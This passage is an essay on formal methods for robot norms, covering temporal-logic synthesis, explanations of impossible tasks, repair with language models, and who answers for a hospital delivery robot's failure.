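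A defender of formal methods can reply that the robot will do something in that living room whether or not anybody has settled the ethics. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that stating assumptions explicitly "exposes the limits of the provided guarantees". Their point is about assumptions, but it extends to norms. Writing down the exception for danger made a priority explicit, so a critic can find it and object. A hand-written program or a trained neural network could have the same priority without anyone having consciously chosen it.

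This reply is good but incomplete. Writing rules down exposes conflicts between them, but it does not reveal a norm that nobody thought to include, such as keeping out of doorways, which was noticed only when people tried to get past the robot. Also, only people who can read the formula can see the choice. *JESSIE* (Kubota, Peterson and colleagues, 2020), another project with Kress-Gazit, reduced that problem with a synthesis system for rehabilitation robots, demonstrated with a program that a clinician had created. This brings the decision closer to the patient, although the clinician makes it.

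Formal rules can fit into an adaptive project if somebody keeps revising them. Hu and colleagues could change their robots' behaviour within minutes by editing a readable text file. But they were researchers watching for problems, and they had the authority to fix them. A family with a home robot may have neither the skill nor the access to do this.

### Robots that weigh norms

Matthias Scheutz, who co-wrote the objection, also builds robots that reason about norms in formal logic. In a 2024 Tufts Now interview, *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he says he prefers "norm alignment" to "value alignment" because machines have no values. He gives the example of opening an umbrella in a meeting, which would violate a norm but nobody's values. He suggests starting with the law and broad principles such as politeness, then adapting to local customs. He has also patented a method that tests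 a copy of the robot's software in simulation and can override or shut down the robot if the copy fails.

Ordinary synthesis produces no controller when norms conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) instead have the robot look for a compromise. They write norms in temporal logic and give them weights, in a model where actions have uncertain outcomes. They demonstrated this only with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, they also estimate each norm's weight from observed behaviour.

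Weights let a robot keep working, but they weaken the guarantees anyone can make about its behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a robot minimises its total penalty, with 10 points for a missed warning and 1 for each second of interruption. It will interrupt to give a five-second warning but stay silent if the warning takes eleven seconds. With an explicit exception for danger, it would give the warning however long it took. Estimating the weights from behaviour has another drawback, because a robot would learn from people who often interrupt each other that interrupting hardly matters.

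One compromise is to use weights mainly for preferences. In *4C*, Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay (2024) combine safety specifications with weighted preferences to customize how a self-driving car behaves, though they have tried it with people only in a small pilot study.

### Rules in ordinary language

Foundation models, large learned models that can follow spoken or written instructions, let people give a robot its norms in plain English. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a Science Robotics paper by Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues, who argue that robot safety depends on context. Pappas's example is that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto somebody's hand is not. The researchers recommend putting explicit written rules, sometimes called AI constitutions, in a model's standing instructions. They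 also want safety checks at several stages and training data that includes safety information.

An engineer could write "never pour hot water where it might scald somebody" in such a constitution. That sentence covers a hand, a foot and a baby in a bath without a symbol for each, but there is no proof that the model will interpret it correctly every time. A formula such as G ¬(PouringHotWater ∧ HandBelow) can come with a proof that the modelled robot never breaks it, but the proof covers only hands. Both kinds of rule fail if the camera misses the person.

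Synthesis programs and language models also differ when rules conflict. A synthesis program cannot produce a controller from "never interrupt" and "warn of danger at once" until somebody changes the specification or its assumptions. A language model will accept both rules and will probably give the warning when a shelf tips over. Most people would want that, but nobody has had to decide how serious a danger must be to justify interrupting, and the model's response may vary with the wording of the instructions.

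Engineers can combine the two. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) combines explicit reasoning about goals with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, and large language models, so that a robot can recognize norms and learn them over time. For the kettle, a language model could choose the actions while a separate monitor, built from a formula, blocks pouring whenever the robot detects a hand below. Engineers could prove that the monitor does this in their model of the robot, but the proof would not cover the language model's other decisions, such as whether to offer a visitor tea in the middle of a conversation.

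## Explaining a robot's limits and deciding who answers for failure

Suppose a hospital robot must bring medicine from the pharmacy to room 12. The room has one door, which the robot cannot open, and patients, nurses and visitors open and shut it as they please. With DoorOpen for an open door, Enter for going through the doorway and Delivered for medicine in the room, the task is:

G (Enter ⇒ DoorOpen)

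F Delivered

The first line allows the robot to go through the doorway only when the door is open. Together the two lines are unrealizable, because people could keep the door shut forever.

An engineer might add the assumption F DoorOpen, meaning that the door opens at some point. That is too weak, because the door could open once while the robot is still in the pharmacy and then stay shut. The robot needs a door that opens again and again, which engineers write as GF DoorOpen: at every step, the door is open or will be open later. The task becomes:

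GF DoorOpen ⇒ [G (Enter ⇒ DoorOpen) ∧ F Delivered]

Now a controller exists. The robot drives to the door, waits, and enters once the door is open. But GF, like F, sets no deadline, so a door that opens once a month satisfies the assumption. If the medicine must arrive within 30 minutes, the task is unrealizable again until somebody assumes that the door will open soon enough.

### Finding the instructions that conflict

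A real hospital robot might have dozens of rules. If it reported only that a task was impossible, its user would have to search through them. *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013) describes a program that narrows the search. Kress-Gazit wrote the paper with Vasumathi Raman, then a doctoral student at Cornell.

When synthesis fails, the program computes a counterstrategy, a way the surroundings could behave that would make the robot fail whatever it does. For room 12, the counterstrategy is that the door stays shut. The program then checks whether the robot would fail in all possible surroundings. If so, the instructions are unsatisfiable, like orders to visit the porch and never enter it. The medicine task is unrealizable but not unsatisfiable, because the robot would succeed if people opened the door.

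The program also distinguishes deadlock, where the robot has no permitted move, from livelock, where it can keep moving forever without reaching a goal. A robot shut out of room 12 is in livelock because it can still drive up and down the corridor. To find the blocked goal, the program starts with no goals and adds them one at a time until synthesis fails.

This early version could identify the goal but not the safety rules that blocked it. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, solved that problem by removing rules one at a time. Suppose the robot must also keep its camera on and stay out of the staff lounge. The delivery is still impossible without the camera rule, so the program discards that rule, and it discards the lounge rule for the same reason. Without the door rule, the modelled robot could drive through a shut door and make the delivery, so the program keeps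 that rule. Only the instruction to deliver and the door rule remain. This result is minimal, because dropping either part would remove the conflict, but it is not always unique. A task can be impossible for several reasons, and which one the program reports may depend on the order in which it tries the rules.

Testing every rule this way can be slow, so Raman and Kress-Gazit also use a faster solver that checks a limited number of steps ahead, but this can produce a misleading explanation. In one of their examples, a robot had to cross a building but was not allowed to enter one region while it sensed a person. When the solver checked eight steps or fewer, its explanation cited only the building's layout, because the robot could not have reached its goal that quickly even without the rule about people. That rule appeared only when the solver checked nine or more steps.

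### Reporting the conflict in plain language

At first the program highlighted the offending sentences in the user's instructions. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) added natural-language explanations of impossible tasks, and *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) extended that work. Kress-Gazit co-wrote both papers. The system records how it turned each English instruction into formulas, so it can trace a conflict between formulas back to the user's words.

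One of their examples is a hospital robot with four instructions: never use the camera in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall, and always keep the camera on. The hall is restricted, so the robot breaks a rule as soon as it starts. The system lists all four instructions as causes. The lounge rule is included because without it the robot could have moved straight into the lounge, where filming is allowed.

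Unrealizable tasks are harder to summarize because the explanation has to include what other people might do. For these tasks, the system offers a game in which the user moves the robot and the program controls the surroundings. In the room 12 task, the door would stay shut on every turn and the map would show the room blacked out. If the user tried to enter, the program would display the rule that forbids it.

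Lignos and colleagues tested part of the system with 14 people, who directed a simulated robot through a search and rescue game by typing ordinary English. The system correctly interpreted 526 of the 559 commands analysed (94.1%), and every participant completed the game. The study did not test whether people understood the system's explanations of impossible tasks, so it is no evidence that a nurse could use such an explanation to correct a robot's orders.

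### Repairing the task

Once the user knows the cause, one repair is to add an assumption such as GF DoorOpen. The assumption lets the proof succeed but doesn't change how the door behaves. Kress-Gazit's later work more often changes what the robot can do.

In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) describe a program that suggests changes to a robot's skills and then tries to turn them into real movements. If a movement is physically impossible, the program rules it out and searches again. It also checks what happens during a skill. For example, a table-setting robot might start and finish with a drink in a safe place but carry it over a laptop on the way. They demonstrated the method on a Baxter robot and a Clearpath Jackal.

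Repairs can also happen while the robot is working. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a monitor that detects when an assumption has failed and a program that weakens the assumption to allow for what happened. If the task has become unrealizable, the program looks for new skills that would make it achievable. For example, if the engineers assumed that the door of room 12 is always open and the robot finds it shut, the program might suggest a route through a connecting door from room 11. An earlier method, which Kress-Gazit also worked on, would have prompted the user to assume that the obstacle repeatedly goes away, an assumption with the same form as GF DoorOpen.

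This kind of monitor can detect an assumption's failure only if it happens at a definite moment. GF DoorOpen never fails that way, because a door shut for a week might still open tomorrow, so no record of the robot's work could prove the assumption false. An assumption that the door opens within ten minutes of the robot's arrival can be proved false, which makes it much more useful to accident investigators.

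Formal methods alone are too slow at finding repairs when there are many symbols. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a project with Kress-Gazit, therefore uses a large language model to propose them. The model first describes the robot's surroundings and controller in ordinary English. It then receives the task and the failed assumption, and proposes new skills. A synthesis program checks whether the task is realizable with those skills. If it isn't, the system gives the model the safety rule that the proposal breaks or the goal that remains out of reach, and the model tries again, up to five times.

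The researchers tested 12 failed assumptions in simulated settings, including a factory, a home laundry and an emergency room, with three attempts at each. The system made a successful repair in 35 of the 36 attempts (97.22%). Without the feedback, the rate fell to 72.22%, and without the English descriptions, it fell to 55.56%. In the smallest setting, the older method took 144 seconds on average and the new one took 92. In the three larger settings, the older method never finished within its 3,000-second limit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few test cases and that the speed comparison may be unfair because the language model ran on faster, better optimized hardware.

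The division of labour makes sense because a bad proposal from the language model cannot pass the check just by sounding plausible. But the check covers only written rules, so a route through room 11 at three in the morning could pass even if it woke a patient there. The engineers also decide which things the robot may change. If they list the door of room 12 as something only other people control, the language model cannot propose a skill that opens it.

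### What the explanation leaves out

These tools explain why a task is impossible as specified, and the system of Lignos and colleagues can also report what the robot is doing now by giving its current goal. Neither kind of answer shows why a learned component behaved as it did. If a neural network mistakes a glass door for a shut one, the robot will report only that it is trying to reach room 12. Lignos and colleagues also exclude failures caused by the robot's physical movement, such as being unable to turn sharply enough to get through a doorway.

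The explanation also depends on what the program treats as fixed. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit take the assumptions to reflect the designer's understanding of the surroundings accurately, and look for the fault in the robot's instructions. For room 12, the program would therefore list the order to deliver and the rule about the door, but not the designer's failure to consider who controls the door. A hospital manager reading the report could easily blame the nurse who gave the order.

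The explanation can show that the robot stayed outside because of the door rule, but it cannot show whether the rule was right for a patient who urgently needed the medicine.

Kress-Gazit and her co-authors give practical reasons for explanations, which help users correct their instructions and can help maintain their trust. She does not call explanation an ethical duty in these papers or in her talk abstracts. Others make the ethical argument. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, made "explicability" one of five principles for AI, covering both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Mark Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argued that people who use AI owe reasons to those it affects. On this view, a list of conflicting instructions may be enough for the nurse who has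 to correct them, but a person still owes the patient an answer about why the medicine did not come.

### Four ways the delivery could fail

Suppose an evening dose reaches room 12 the next morning, and the patient becomes seriously ill. There are at least four possible explanations, and who is responsible depends on which is correct. Sorting failures this way is an inference from how synthesis works, not a view Kress-Gazit has stated.

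The real robot may have behaved differently from its verified model. Perhaps the proof treats going through the doorway as a single step, but the robot needs six seconds and the door swings shut after four. People opened the door all evening, as the proof assumed, but the robot had to back away every time. This suggests that responsibility lies with the engineers who modelled the robot and tested it at real doors, or with the maintenance staff if a worn wheel had slowed it down. Such gaps between model and robot are hard to avoid. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) list model fidelity among the challenges of using synthesis in the real world.

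An assumption may have failed when a nurse locked the door overnight because of an infection. The nurse caused the delay but may not have known that the robot's guarantee depended on the door being unlocked. In that case, the designers should explain why they chose the assumption, and the hospital's managers should explain why nobody checked it against the ward's rules.

The specification may have left out something, such as a deadline or an instruction to alert a nurse after ten minutes at a shut door. Responsibility would then seem to lie with the people who wrote the specification and whoever should have told them when patients need their medicine.

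Finally, perhaps nobody should have given the robot this task. If the patient could not safely wait for the dose, a person should have carried it. This suggests that the managers who approved the robot for such medicines and the staff member who sent it are responsible, even if the proof about the controller is correct.

The same failure can have more than one explanation. The locked door broke an assumption, but the specification was also at fault for not requiring an alert to a nurse, which would have made the failure harmless. The sorting therefore gives investigators a list of people to question, but it doesn't settle who is responsible.

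### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control behaviour it has learned for itself. The delivery robot's controller mostly avoids this problem because it follows from a specification that people wrote and can reread, but the robot's camera software may not. If a neural network misjudges the door even though the engineers tested it as carefully as anyone could, classifying the accident as "departed from its model" identifies the faulty part but doesn't show that anybody was negligent.

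In *Mind the gap*, David Gunkel (2020) discusses three responses to such gaps. One treats robots as tools for which people always answer, another gives machines some responsibility of their own, and a third spreads responsibility across a network of people and machines. The four explanations above all place responsibility on people, but only because the sorting assumes that a robot cannot be responsible, so they are no argument against someone who rejects that assumption. The assumption is still reasonable for the delivery robot, which cannot understand blame or compensate the patient. Spreading responsibility fits the overlapping causes better, but it lets the engineers, the managers and the nurse easily blame one another.

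Peter Asaro approaches the problem through law. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he points out that autonomous systems may behave in ways their makers and users cannot predict, and that the systems are not proper legal or moral agents. In an earlier chapter, *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn* (2012), he discusses how product liability can apply to robots, including when a maker fails to warn of a risk or to take proper care. A written assumption is relevant to both failures. If the hospital received it in a form its staff could understand, it may count as a warning. It also shows that the designers knew the robot depended on the door, so it is harder for them to excuse having no plan for a locked one.

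So a record of assumptions and door openings could show that the door was locked from 8 p.m. and that the guarantee therefore did not apply, but not whether the nurse, the managers or the designers should answer for the harm. That depends on what each of them knew, what they could have done and what their jobs required.

A more cynical objection is that designers could use assumptions to protect themselves. They could assume that staff check the corridor every five minutes and never leave a door shut while the robot is waiting. The proof would be valid, and after almost any accident the designers could say that the staff had broken an assumption. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

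But an assumption is a condition of a proof, and writing it down does not create a duty for anyone else. The nurse has a duty to open the door only if someone with the authority to assign that task did so, told the nurse about it and left enough time to do it. Before buying the robot, a hospital can also compare the listed assumptions with a normal night shift. It can ask for the weakest assumptions that would suffice, like those Schuppe and colleagues calculate, and require a reason for anything stronger.

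But a list of assumptions protects staff only if someone outside the design team reads it and can reject the assumptions. If the hospital signs the contract without asking the nurses, the list may do little more than give the designers a defence.
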